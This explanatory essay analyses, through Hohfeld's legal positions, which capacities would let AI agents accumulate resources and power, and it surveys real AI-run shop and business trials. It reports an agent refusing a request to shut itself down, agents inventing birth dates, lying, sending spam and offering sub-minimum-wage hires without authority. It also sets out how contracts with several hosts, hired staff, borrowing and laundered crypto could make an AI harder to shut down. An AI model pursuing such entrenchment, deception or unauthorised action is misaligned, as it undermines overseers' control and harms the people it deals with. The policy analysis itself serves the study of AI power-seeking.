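# Which legal capacities would let AI agents accumulate resources and power

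## Hohfeld's legal positions and what personhood bundles together

AI agents are software systems that pursue goals over many steps with little human supervision. Companies already let them trade and buy on company accounts. But Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) found in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that every legal system to have ruled on the matter treats AI systems as objects, like cars or pet dogs, rather than as subjects who can hold rights and duties. Lawyers have debated changing this since at least 1992. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause (Kurki, 2019, *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*).

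To understand how legal rights for AI would affect wealth and influence, we need to ask which particular legal positions would help an AI agent gain, keep and multiply resources, beyond what it can already do for a principal (the person or company it acts for). Much of the debate is about whether AI should have rights at all, which is too broad a question for this purpose. In ordinary speech, "rights" covers both protection from cruelty and the ability to sign a lease, sue a debtor or sell a patent. Protection from cruelty alone would not make an AI agent richer, but one that could sign, sue and sell could earn money, keep it out of its developer's reach and invest it.

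This question arises from a worry about power-seeking, which means gaining resources, influence or security because they help with almost any goal. A misaligned AI system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might seek power without greed or fear of death. Money and computing time would help it pursue its goals, and people able to shut it down could stop it. Kurki applies this reasoning to the law with a hypothetical system built to amass wealth. The system would compare the profits of insider trading with the likely fine and pick the option with the higher expected value. It would also avoid conduct that might lead a court to disable it, since it could not then reach its goals.

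### Four positions and their counterparts

Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist, set out a way to separate the different meanings of "rights" in two *Yale Law Journal* articles, published in 1913 and 1917. In the first, *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, Hohfeld (1913) complained that judges and scholars used the single word "right" for four different relations and drew false conclusions as a result. He thought formal definitions of these relations were close to useless, so he arranged them by "correlatives" and "opposites" instead. A correlative is the position the other party must hold, so if Ana has a claim against Ben, Ben has a duty to Ana. An opposite is the position the holder cannot have at the same time. Hohfeld's favourite example was a piece of land, and a single field can illustrate all four relations.

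| Position | Meaning | The other party has (correlative) | The holder lacks (opposite) | Ana owns a field next to Ben's house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone else owes the holder a duty | Duty | No-claim | Ben must stay off the field |
| Privilege | The holder has no duty to refrain | No-claim | Duty | Ana may walk across the field, and Ben cannot demand that she stay off |
| Power | The holder can change legal positions | Exposure | Disability | Ana can sell the field, after which Ben must stay off it for the buyer's sake |
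| Immunity | Someone else cannot change the holder's position | Disability | Exposure | Ben cannot sell Ana's field or give it away |

Hohfeld called exposure "liability", which can be confused with owing damages. He wrote "no-right" where later writers often write "no-claim", and he suggested "claim" as a term for a right in the strict sense.

Claims and privileges are easy to confuse. Hohfeld distinguished them with an example in which the owners of a shrimp salad tell a guest to eat it if he can, without promising to stay out of his way. The guest has a privilege to eat the salad, so he wrongs nobody by eating it. But he has no claim against interference, so an owner who holds on to the dish does not wrong him. Strangers are in the same position when a company lets them run programs on its idle computers without promising to keep the machines on. The access is valuable to them, but they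 have no legal complaint if the company ends it.

Claims and privileges determine what people must do and may do. Powers and immunities govern how those and other legal positions can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the example of a ship's captain who orders a sailor to scrub the deck. The order creates a duty to scrub and ends the sailor's privilege of leaving the deck dirty. An admiral who relieves the captain of command uses a power to remove a power. The entry illustrates immunity with the United States Congress, which cannot impose a duty on citizens to kneel daily before a cross. Congress has a disability, and each citizen has the matching immunity.

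A power can be worth money before anyone uses it. Hohfeld imagines a letter offering land for $10,000 when the land is worth $15,000. The recipient does not yet own the land or have a claim to it, but has the power to create a binding sale by posting an acceptance. Hohfeld values that power at about $5,000. An inventory of an AI agent's resources that counted only the things it owned would miss such powers.

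Hohfeld also distinguished a legal power from the physical ability to act and from the privilege of acting. If a landowner has promised one neighbour never to sell to another but does so anyway, the sale is valid because she had the power to sell. She has still breached a duty to the first neighbour, because as against that neighbour she lacked the privilege of selling. Legislators can therefore try to keep an AI agent from buying servers in two ways. They can forbid the purchase, which removes a privilege, but the contract may still be valid, and the rule then depends on someone noticing the breach and punishing it. Or they can withhold the power to contract, so that the agent's order creates no obligation for a court to enforce. Neither measure removes the agent's physical ability to obtain servers, since a seller can still take payment without asking questions and switch the machines on.

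In the 1917 article, Hohfeld considered how many people a position binds. *Hohfeld at the Crossroads* (Balganesh, Sichelman and Smith) explains that Hohfeld denied that an owner has a right in a thing. The owner instead has many similar rights, each against a different person, and most of those people are unidentified. Hohfeld called these rights "multital" and a right against one person or a few "paucital". Sreenivasan (2024) calls this the most idiosyncratic part of Hohfeld's account, and critics still dispute it, but the contrast matters in practice either way. A contract for computing time binds only the seller and is worth little if the seller fails, whereas owning a computer puts everyone else under a duty to leave it alone.

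A larger gap in Hohfeld's scheme is that it lacks a theory of how positions combine. Balganesh and colleagues note that he acknowledged the need for one but did not live to supply it. Many later readers have treated a combination as the sum of its parts, which is a risky assumption when assessing an AI agent's resources. For example, a power to sue is worth very little to an entity with no claims to enforce, but much more to one with a thousand unpaid invoices.

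### An AI agent obtains $500 of server time

Suppose a software company tells its AI agent to finish a large data-processing job, and the agent orders $500 of server time from a hosting company whose price page legally counts as an offer. The order changes several legal positions, none of which the agent itself holds today.

The host's offer gave the company a power to bind both sides by accepting, and the company used that power through the AI agent's order. Kurki analyses the trading software of investment banks in the same way. Any trade the software makes is in the bank's name, and the bank must honour it, so the software's legal role resembles that of a pen used to sign a contract. A human purchasing manager who placed the same order would instead be a legal agent, someone authorised to change another's legal position. Hohfeld describes agency as a grant of powers to the legal agent,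 with a matching exposure for the principal. Some lawyers would treat AI systems as representatives of this kind. The server time would still belong to the company, but an order outside the AI agent's authority might not bind it, so the main effect would be to shift risk.

Now let the AI agent buy the same server time in its own name, with money of its own.

| Position | Today, with the company as principal | If the AI agent bought in its own name |
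|---|---|---|
| Power to accept the host's offer | Company, acting through the AI agent | AI agent |
| Claim that the host supply the server time (the host has the duty) | Company | AI agent |
| Duty to pay the $500 (the host has the claim) | Company | AI agent |
| Privilege of running programs on the servers (the host has no claim that they stop) | Company | AI agent |
| Power to cancel, or to resell unused time, where the terms allow it | Company | AI agent |
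| Power to sue if the host does not deliver | Company | AI agent, if the courts are open to it |
| Immunity from having others sell or reassign the server time | Company | AI agent, and the company is now one of those others |
| Exposure to creditors who win a court order | Company | AI agent |

The same program runs on the same machines for the same number of hours in both cases, but they differ in what the company can do if it changes its mind. Today it can cancel the job, hand the remaining hours to another project and close the account without anyone's agreement, because everything involved is its own. In the second case it has a disability, meaning that it lacks the legal power to cancel a contract to which it is not a party or to reassign hours that belong to someone else.

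The company would not necessarily also owe the AI agent a duty not to interfere. Hohfeld criticised the English judge Lord Lindley for inferring from a person's liberty to deal with others that everyone has a duty not to prevent those dealings. A liberty implies only that others have no claim against its exercise. Any further protection is a question of "justice and policy" and needs its own justification. So a legislature that let AI agents buy server time would not, by doing so, forbid their developers to interfere.

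The right-hand column also contains burdens. The AI agent owes the $500, and the host cannot collect it from the company if the agent doesn't pay. Hosts would be reluctant to sell on those terms to a buyer with no assets, so the power to contract is of little use to an AI agent that cannot own money. Kurki similarly argues that an AI system could owe compensation for an accident, in any practical sense, only if it could also own property.

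Hohfeld's wording suggests that software could not hold these positions. He defines a power by reference to facts under the "volitional control" of human beings, and his first condition for an ordinary contract is that each party is human. But his list of conditions describes the legal rules of the time, which legislatures can change. Corporations already make contracts, although they do so through people. Under the functional test Kurki proposes, contracting with an AI system makes sense if its business partners can rely on it to adjust its later behaviour to what it has signed. For legal purposes, the system need not have a conscious experience of understanding the contract. Kurki assumes a system that can act like a human being in the relevant respects. How reliably an AI agent keeps its contracts is an empirical question, and the answer will vary between systems.

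Hohfeld disliked using the word "capacity" for any of these positions, and kept it for the facts that qualify someone to hold them, such as being of age. Lawyers now use the word more loosely, and the looser sense is more useful for discussing AI agents. In this sense, a legal capacity is a usable package of positions, such as the capacity to own property. Owning even one computer combines all four kinds of position.

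### Personhood granted in parts

Legal personhood is, roughly, the status of an entity that can hold legal positions in its own name. Many writers take this to mean that anything with a right or a duty is a legal person. Kurki calls this the Orthodox View and tests it with a hypothetical Robot Welfare Act, passed after a society comes to believe that household robots feel pain. The Act prohibits certain gratuitous acts of cruelty toward them. If the robots matter morally for their own sake, the Act gives them rights. Kurki thinks these rights would not make the robots legal persons, because animals have such protections today and slaves once had them, yet the law has classed both as non-persons.

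The Act would do little for a robot's finances. In Hohfeld's terms, it gives each robot a claim against cruel treatment and everyone else a duty not to be cruel, but it gives no robot a power. A robot still cannot accept the host's offer, and if it finds $500 in the street, the law gives the money to someone else. Its owner can still sell it. The so-called rights to contract and to sell are mostly powers. The power to contract is an ability to create new claims and duties, and the power to sell is an ability to transfer existing ones to someone else. Campaigns for robot welfare and robot commerce could therefore both call their demands "AI rights" while seeking almost entirely different legal changes.

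Kurki's alternative, the Bundle Theory, treats legal personhood as a cluster of incidents that a legislature or court can grant in part. *Beyond Dualism(s)* (Folková, 2024) describes the result as a spectrum from full to partial personhood. Passive incidents protect their holder, and an infant is a legal person mainly through these. Active incidents involve acting within the law, by making contracts, managing property or answering for wrongs. Kurki argues that only a being that matters for its own sake could be a purely passive legal person. An AI system that does not matter for its own sake could become a legal person only through active incidents, meaning its duties or the powers it exercises.

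The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also divides rights into active and passive, but draws the line differently. There, privileges and powers are active because they concern the holder's own conduct, while claims and immunities are passive because they restrict other people. On that division, the AI agent's claim to its server time is a passive right, although it could have got the claim only by contracting. Passive rights can therefore still carry risk where wealth is concerned. In places where minors can own property, a child can be rich without being able to sign anything, because an adult manages the fortune and the law keeps it separate from the adult's own. An AI agent would need privileges and powers to build a fortune by itself, and claims and immunities to keep it.

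The incidents of personhood that matter most for gathering resources do not, on Kurki's account, depend on whether the system is conscious. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, go further and set the question of consciousness aside. They treat personhood as a set of obligations that societies assign to solve practical problems, and they would let an AI system contract, or be subject to sanctions, without any finding about consciousness.

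Bundles can also consist almost entirely of burdens. Courts in the American South before the Civil War held slaves criminally responsible while the law denied them nearly every other element of legal personhood. Kurki notes that an AI system could have a similar status, in which it would be legally responsible for its wrongs but own nothing.

Kurki sorts the many possible legal statuses between a tool and a full legal person along two scales. Separateness concerns how far the AI agent's assets and debts are kept apart from its owner's. Independency concerns whether anyone else supervises the agent's decisions or can undo them. The company's order for $500 of server time ranks at the bottom of both scales, because the assets belong to the company and the law treats the order as the company's act. A teenager with savings ranks high on separateness because her father's creditors cannot take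 her money, but lower on independency because her father has some say over how she spends it.

Roman law had an arrangement close to what a company might want for its AI agent. A slave owner could grant a slave a fund called a *peculium*, with which the slave traded and ran up debts. The owner took title to whatever the slave acquired, owed the slave's creditors no more than the fund was worth, and could end the arrangement at will. Kurki compares this to a bank that sets up a subsidiary, lets an AI system run it and stays out of the individual trades. Even if the AI system controlled a great deal of money in practice, Kurki would deny that it was a legal person, because the bank could revoke everything. In Hohfeld's terms, the AI system has no immunity against its owner. The owner's power to revoke is a safeguard against power-seeking, but it works only if the owner notices a problem and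 wants to act on it, and an owner who is making money from the arrangement has a reason not to act.

The *peculium* also exposes a weakness in the right-hand column of the $500 table. If the AI agent owned its server time but the company still owned the AI agent, the company could not reassign the hours, but it could delete the software that was using them. Kurki lists freedom from being anyone's property among the incidents of personhood. Without that freedom, an AI agent keeps its other legal positions only until its owner decides to delete it.

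Not everyone accepts that legal personhood can be divided. Alexander and colleagues point out that most legal systems, including those of the United States, Canada and Europe, draw a binary line between subjects and objects. They quote a New York judge who held in 2015, in a case brought on behalf of chimpanzees, that there is "no 'in-between' position of personhood" for the purpose of establishing rights. By contrast, Forrest (2024), a former federal judge, finds gradations throughout American history in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, with some people holding fewer rights than others and corporations holding their own set.

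The two views conflict less than they seem to. A court may have to decide whether or not an entity is a legal person, but different kinds of legal person can still hold different legal positions. A corporation, for example, is fully a legal person but cannot marry. Alexander and colleagues themselves distinguish natural persons, whom the law recognises, from "fictional" persons such as corporations, which the law creates. A legislature that creates a fictional person can choose which legal positions it holds. The binary line is therefore an obstacle for a judge who wants to give an AI agent one right without making it a legal person, but much less of an obstacle for a legislature drafting a new kind of entity.

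Accountability is the most common reason for wanting such an entity, but a bundle designed for accountability tends to include other legal positions too. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs, runs for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm, leaving nobody to sue. They suggest that a judgment against the agent could be enforced against its operating capital, much as maritime law lets a court arrest a ship and sell it when the owner fails to appear. Alexander and colleagues read the ship cases more narrowly. In their view, proceedings against a ship let a court deal with the property of absent people but give the ship no standing of its own. On that reading, the precedent supports seizing the AI agent's server credits but not letting the agent own them. The difference matters because, unless someone else insures it, an AI agent can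 pay a fine or damages only if the law first lets it have money. Having money means holding claims, powers and at least some immunities as well as the duty to pay.

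## What AI agents can already do without rights of their own

AI agents already buy, sell and hire, although the law treats them as property or tools and they own none of the money they handle. A new legal capacity would matter only for what it added to these existing abilities.

A person controls something if she can use it, move it or pass it on, and she is legally entitled to it if a court would treat it as hers. A car thief controls the car but isn't entitled to it, so he has no legal complaint if the police take it from him. A child whose father manages her savings is entitled to them but doesn't control them. Courts will protect an owner even against strangers, whereas someone who only has control keeps it only until a stronger person, or one with a better legal claim, takes it.

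AI agents can gain control of money by three routes, none of which makes them owners.

| Route | Who owns the proceeds | Who can stop it | What the AI agent cannot get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a principal's accounts | The principal | The principal, its bank, and whoever runs the software | Anything in its own name |
| Holding the key to a digital wallet | Usually the person or company behind the AI agent | Whoever runs the software or has a copy of the key, and some coin issuers | Bank accounts, land and registered securities, unless a person or company holds them |
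| Paying or persuading people | Those people, or the principal whose money they handle | The people themselves, by refusing or by keeping the assets | Promises or employment contracts that it could enforce |

### Using a principal's accounts

An AI agent with a company's card and passwords can acquire almost anything the company could, including land, shares and bank deposits, but always in the company's name. The leading American summary of agency law, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), describes agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it, so software does not fit the standard definition of a legal agent. The software's orders can still bind the company, as a bank's automated trades bind the bank.

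An AI agent can be presented as the owner of a business without legally owning it. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, runs a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. Its manager is Luna, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The shop's website describes an "AI-owned boutique" and gives Luna's title as "Owner". But the company's two human founders signed the lease, as Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* reports, and Luna pays for stock with a corporate credit card. When Sherwood News asked Luna about ownership, it replied that Andon Labs had built it and the store's infrastructure, "so they own the outcome." A chatbot's answer is poor evidence of legal ownership, but the lease and the card also suggest that the shop belongs to the company.

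The founders can also cancel the card or switch Luna off. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial of another Andon Labs system, Vendo, which bought supplies for a conference. When a journalist asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, it refused. This could stop only someone without access to the software. Vendo had no immunity against Andon Labs, which could have shut it down without its cooperation.

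### How well AI agents run businesses

How much this route matters depends on whether AI agents can make money. Kolt discusses a test that the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed in 2023, in which a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Luna also started with $100,000, in April 2026. By September it had $60,000 left, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a digest of press reports.

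AI agents have done better with vending machines. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month and lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling goods below cost. For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and added a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It also required the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

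A second AI agent, installed as chief executive to impose discipline, did much less. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Anthropic attributes this partly to the two agents sharing the same underlying model, which gave them the same blind spots. A company that relies on one AI agent to supervise another's spending may have the same problem.

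The shopkeeper made its profits in a sheltered setting, where most of the customers worked for Anthropic and people delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. Anthropic also withheld access to a payment interface, so the shopkeeper had to check with a human before every purchase. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* who tested a similar machine in their newsroom manipulated it into giving away its whole stock.

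Shops with rent and wages have proved harder to run profitably. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an AI agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening in mid-April and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, though much of the spending was on one-time setup costs. Both businesses were still losing money in September, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' own account.

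In the newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three leading models each invented and ran five online businesses, this time with no rent or staff. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a payment processor, email and a web browser. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money.

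| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. Claude's business, which sold same-day funeral programmes, had the largest loss, $503. It was one of the few to sell anything, but it spent more on advertising than the $338 it brought in from two orders. The total loss of $2,742 leaves out the cost of running the models. But the agents had only 77 hours, and few human founders would turn a profit by the fourth day. The results are therefore better evidence about how AI agents start businesses than about what they could earn in a year.

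An earlier trial had a similar outcome. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes how the company gave an OpenAI model a working iPhone app, a bank account, a virtual card and a computer for 24 hours, with instructions to grow the business as much as possible. The app gained five users and no revenue, and the cash balance fell from $350 to $250.50.

For now, a lack of business skill limits AI agents more than the law does, because an agent with the right to keep its profits would usually not make any. This could change quickly. In late 2024, when Andon Labs began building a simulated vending business, the models struggled to carry out several steps in a row. One tried to contact the FBI after concluding that someone had hacked its bank account. By the end of 2025, the best models could run a real vending machine at a profit.

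The December test also showed where the lack of legal status already hinders AI agents. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, and it filed 21 requests for human help. Some sign-up forms asked for a date of birth. Claude refused to invent one, while Gemini twice made one up. These obstacles cause minor delays when a human can fill in the form, but they could block an AI agent with no principal from accessing advertising, payments and banking.

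### Holding the key to a digital wallet

Cryptocurrency removes some of these identity checks. A currency such as bitcoin is a shared record of how many coins each address holds. Every address has a matching secret number, called a private key. The network accepts any transfer with a valid signature from that key, whether a person or a program signed it. An AI agent with the key can therefore move coins without a bank's approval.

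Holding the key gives control of the coins, but it doesn't settle who owns them. A thief who copies a key can empty the wallet, but the victim can still sue to get the coins back. If an AI agent earns coins while working for a company, the company has the natural claim to them. If the owner has died, as in the example from Leibo and colleagues, the software and the coins would ordinarily pass to heirs, who could claim both if they knew about them, though in practice nobody may come forward.

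Whoever runs an AI agent's software can stop it, and anyone with a copy of the key to its coins can move them before the agent does. Companies that issue coins pegged to the dollar can freeze them at a particular address. Bitcoin has no issuer to freeze it, so a court would have to reach someone who has the key. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a cryptographic address could help identify an AI agent so that others can hold it to its obligations. But identifying the agent would not be enough to collect a debt from it, because the coins can be moved only with the key.

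An AI agent with a crypto wallet can take part in the ordinary economy only through people and companies. Banks and major exchanges have to identify their customers, and ownership of land and most securities depends on registers that record a legal owner. An agent with $1 million in bitcoin could pay a server company that accepts bitcoin, but it could not put a house in its own name.

The best-known crypto fortune linked to an AI agent is that of Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand developer Andy Ayrey connected to a social media account in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin that summer. In October an unknown person launched a joke cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, which Truth Terminal promoted. Supporters sent coins to the chatbot's wallet, which soon held more than $1 million. The case is evidence that software can attract money, but weaker evidence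 that it can keep it, because the coins could legally belong only to Ayrey or to an entity set up to hold them.

Developers are now trying to use companies to combine wallets with bank accounts. According to the blog Rentier Digital, an AI agent called Manfred has a limited liability company, an insured bank account and a crypto wallet, and its developer, Justice Conder, filled in the form. Claw Times asserts that the company "belongs to the agent", but an AI agent cannot own a company under current law. Both sources are weak. The financial firm Meow sells a similar service. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) advertises that an AI agent can form a company and open its bank account in one conversation, but that conversation is with a human customer.

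### Paying or persuading people

The third route is to get people to do what an AI agent cannot do itself. Lichtenberg reports that the AI agent running Andon Labs' café advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made job offers. Luna hired two full-time workers for the San Francisco shop. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how, in August 2026, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after losing track of the lateness policy it had written. An employee with a complaint about wages or dismissal could bring it only against Andon Labs.

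Project Vend also showed the limits of an AI agent's authority. After a report of shoplifting, the AI shopkeeper began negotiating to hire a staff member as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It backed off when a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone.

An AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet could try to hire people without a person or company acting as the employer. Suppose it sends a stranger $200,000 in cryptocurrency to buy a small warehouse and fill it with computers. The stranger becomes the legal owner of the warehouse. If he changes the locks and sells the machines, no court would hear a claim from the AI agent. A builder who works for the AI agent on credit could not sue it for an unpaid bill either. Both sides can reduce the risk by making small payments in stages, but this works much better for a week of data entry than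 for building a data centre.

An AI agent can persuade people to help it instead of paying them, as Truth Terminal did with its donors, but their promises are just as hard to enforce. A supporter who promises to hold shares for an agent can sell them and keep the money. In the shop experiments, people also often persuaded the agent. Anthropic's staff once convinced the AI shopkeeper that a man named Mihir had won an election to run its business, and the project's overseers had to step in.

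### Whether a system willing to break the law would need rights

An AI system prepared to break the law may have no use for legal capacity, since it could steal coins, open accounts under false names and blackmail people into acting for it. Gemini took a small step in that direction when it invented birth dates, and Bottleneck Labs reports that its AI agent lied and sent spam. Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents already act in ways that comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status. If lawbreaking systems can do without legal capacity, denying AI systems the right to own property would restrain only those that obey rules anyway.

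Human criminals pay heavily to launder money, which suggests that lawful wealth is useful even to those who can get money illegally. Clean money is easier to store because a bank will hold it and a land registry will record what it buys, whereas an exchange may freeze stolen cryptocurrency when it arrives. Clean money is also easier to use for large purchases. A false birth date may be enough to open an advertising account, but the seller of $500 million worth of chips will want to know who is buying and whom to sue. Lawful owners can also defend what they have, whereas an AI agent cannot go to the police when a hacker empties its secret wallet without exposing itself. Kolt expects AI agents to use contracts and courts for much the same reason that people do, because these help them cooperate and compete.

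The strength of this reply depends on how much money a system needs and over what period. If it needed $5,000 to rent servers for a week and copy itself elsewhere, a right to own property would help it little, so withholding that right would do little to stop it. The right would be a great help to a system trying to accumulate billions of dollars over ten years. Legal capacity could even help a system that steals, since it could hide the stolen money in a lawful business.

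An AI agent can also legally control large sums by staying useful to a rich company. It could then use the company's bank accounts, lawyers and credit rating, and few sellers would hesitate to deal with it. The agent would lose this control when the company revoked its access, and the company would keep everything the agent had earned.

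## Making contracts

An AI agent that could make contracts in its own name could hire people and rent servers without going through a company's account. In Hohfeld's terms, the capacity to contract is mainly a legal power, but anyone who uses it also gives other people legal powers over them.

Suppose such an AI agent offers Maya, a freelance engineer, $2,000 to repair the cooling system in a server room. The offer gives Maya the power to bind them both to a contract by accepting. The agent can usually withdraw the offer until she does. Once she accepts, the agent has a claim to the repair and Maya has a claim to the $2,000. If either breaks the contract, the other can sue for compensation.

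The power to make contracts is useful to an AI agent because others can enforce those contracts against it. Maya turns down other work that week because she can hold the agent to its word. If the contract bound only her, she would want to be paid first. Minors have this problem. In most American states, a sixteen-year-old can back out of most contracts while the adult on the other side cannot, so sellers often ask for cash or a parent's signature.

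### Contracts that software makes today

Software already makes contracts in large numbers, and courts enforce them against the people and companies that use it. The main American rule comes from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model statute published in 1999 by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an overview by the law firm Proskauer. UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. The official comments give the example of a carmaker's computer that orders parts within preset limits and a supplier's computer that confirms the order and processes the shipment. Under the comments, the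 intention that a contract normally requires comes from how people program and use the machines.

The contract binds the people using the electronic agent, or their company. The comments on section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) treat the agent as a tool and count its acts as those of the person using it. The drafters foresaw programs that could learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left courts free to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" to include them. Doing so would let more kinds of software bind their users, but it would not make the software a party to the contract. UETA covers only dealings between "persons", but its list of persons ends with "any other legal or commercial entity", so a state that made AI agents legal entities under another law might bring them within UETA without amending it.

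The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (U.S. Code, *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*) similarly bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, but it explicitly requires the agent's action to be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". An AI agent that acts on no one's behalf cannot meet that condition.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) takes the same approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in 2024 as a template for national legislatures. The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality.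 To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from its actions.

The user therefore bears the risk of a bad order, though an optional article limits this risk. Suppose a company's AI agent orders 10,000 servers instead of ten. Under the article, the seller could not rely on the order if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

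*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, concerned what happens when programs agree on an absurd price. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2, a trading firm, bought and sold through its own software. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing orders, so the program lost access to outside prices. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough collateral, and it bought ether, a cryptocurrency, on their behalf at the best price available.

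B2C2's programmer had set that price, 10 bitcoin for one ether, as a fallback so that the software would keep running if the exchange had too few orders to work from. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2's software sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The majority held that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had no right to cancel them, although no human had approved the price when the programs traded.

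Quoine had argued that the trades rested on a mistake. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that, to test this, the judges asked whether B2C2's programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the software's offer, and acted to take advantage of this. They considered the whole period from the writing of the program to the trade.

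This approach suited B2C2's software because it was deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same outputs. A programmer's knowledge reveals much less about an AI agent that devises its own offers. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* focuses on whose state of mind should count in that case. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on state of mind to its Model Law but left the matter to judges.

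### What contracting in its own name would add

*From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that AI systems do not need personhood to take part in commerce, because laws such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) already validate the deals they make for humans. Kolt imagines a startup whose AI agents buy market data, license other firms' inventions and close a deal with an investor. The startup could be the party to all of these contracts. The four uses of contract that matter most for gathering resources are hiring, renting computers, borrowing and making promises to strangers. A company can do all four for its AI agent, but the company then holds the resulting claims, whereas an agent that could contract in its own name would hold them itself.

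**Hiring.** The AI agent Luna can choose a shop assistant today, but Andon Labs is the employer and can overrule it. If an AI agent were the employer, the worker would owe the work to the agent, and the developer could not dismiss her. An engineer hired by the agent to keep a server room running might breach her contract by switching the machines off at the developer's request. Courts do not force people to keep working for an employer, so at worst she would owe compensation.

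**Renting computing capacity.** An AI agent has little security if its host can close its account at any time. A three-year reservation would give the agent a claim to the capacity, and a host that ended the deal early would owe damages. An agent with reservations at five hosts would be harder to shut down than one with a single account, because each host would have a financial reason to keep providing capacity. A cautious host would weaken this security by keeping a contractual right to suspend the service.

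**Borrowing.** A loan lets a borrower use more money than it has, which magnifies both gains and losses. This is called leverage. Suppose an AI agent has $100,000, borrows $400,000 for a year at 6% interest, and puts the $500,000 into a business. It owes $24,000 in interest.

| Return of the business over the year | Result on $100,000 without the loan | Result with the loan, after interest |
|---|---|---|
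| 10% gain | $10,000 gain | $26,000 gain |
| 6% gain | $6,000 gain | $6,000 gain |
| 10% loss | $10,000 loss | $74,000 loss |
| 20% loss | $20,000 loss | $124,000 loss |

The return on the borrower's own money is *r* + (*D*/*E*)(*r* − *i*), where *r* is the return of the business, *i* the interest rate, *D* the debt and *E* the borrower's own money. If the business returns 10%, the interest rate is 6% and the borrower has four dollars of debt for each dollar of its own, the return is 10% + 4 × (10% − 6%), or 26%. Money growing at 26% a year doubles in three years, compared with just over seven years at 10%. The AI agent could sustain that growth only if the business kept earning 10% and lenders kept lending four dollars for each dollar it had.

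Borrowing helps a business only if it earns more on the borrowed money than it pays in interest. All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' December test lost money, and AI agents with that record would lose money faster if they borrowed. In the last row of the table, the AI agent has lost everything and still owes $24,000 it cannot pay. The lender bears that loss, which gives a borrower with little of its own money at stake a reason to gamble, so lenders charge more, lend less or demand collateral.

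If an AI agent could enter binding contracts, a builder who had never heard of it could start work now and bill it later. The argument that contracts would give humans and AI systems a reason to keep the peace depends on the same ability.

Software can replace some of these promises. An AI agent could lock cryptocurrency in a "smart contract", a program that releases the money when a condition is met. The builder could then see that the money was there. But the AI agent must already have the money and cannot use it while it is locked up, so the method provides no credit. The program also cannot inspect the building, so someone has to report whether the roof leaks, and the two sides may disagree.

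### AI agents with no principal, or with different aims

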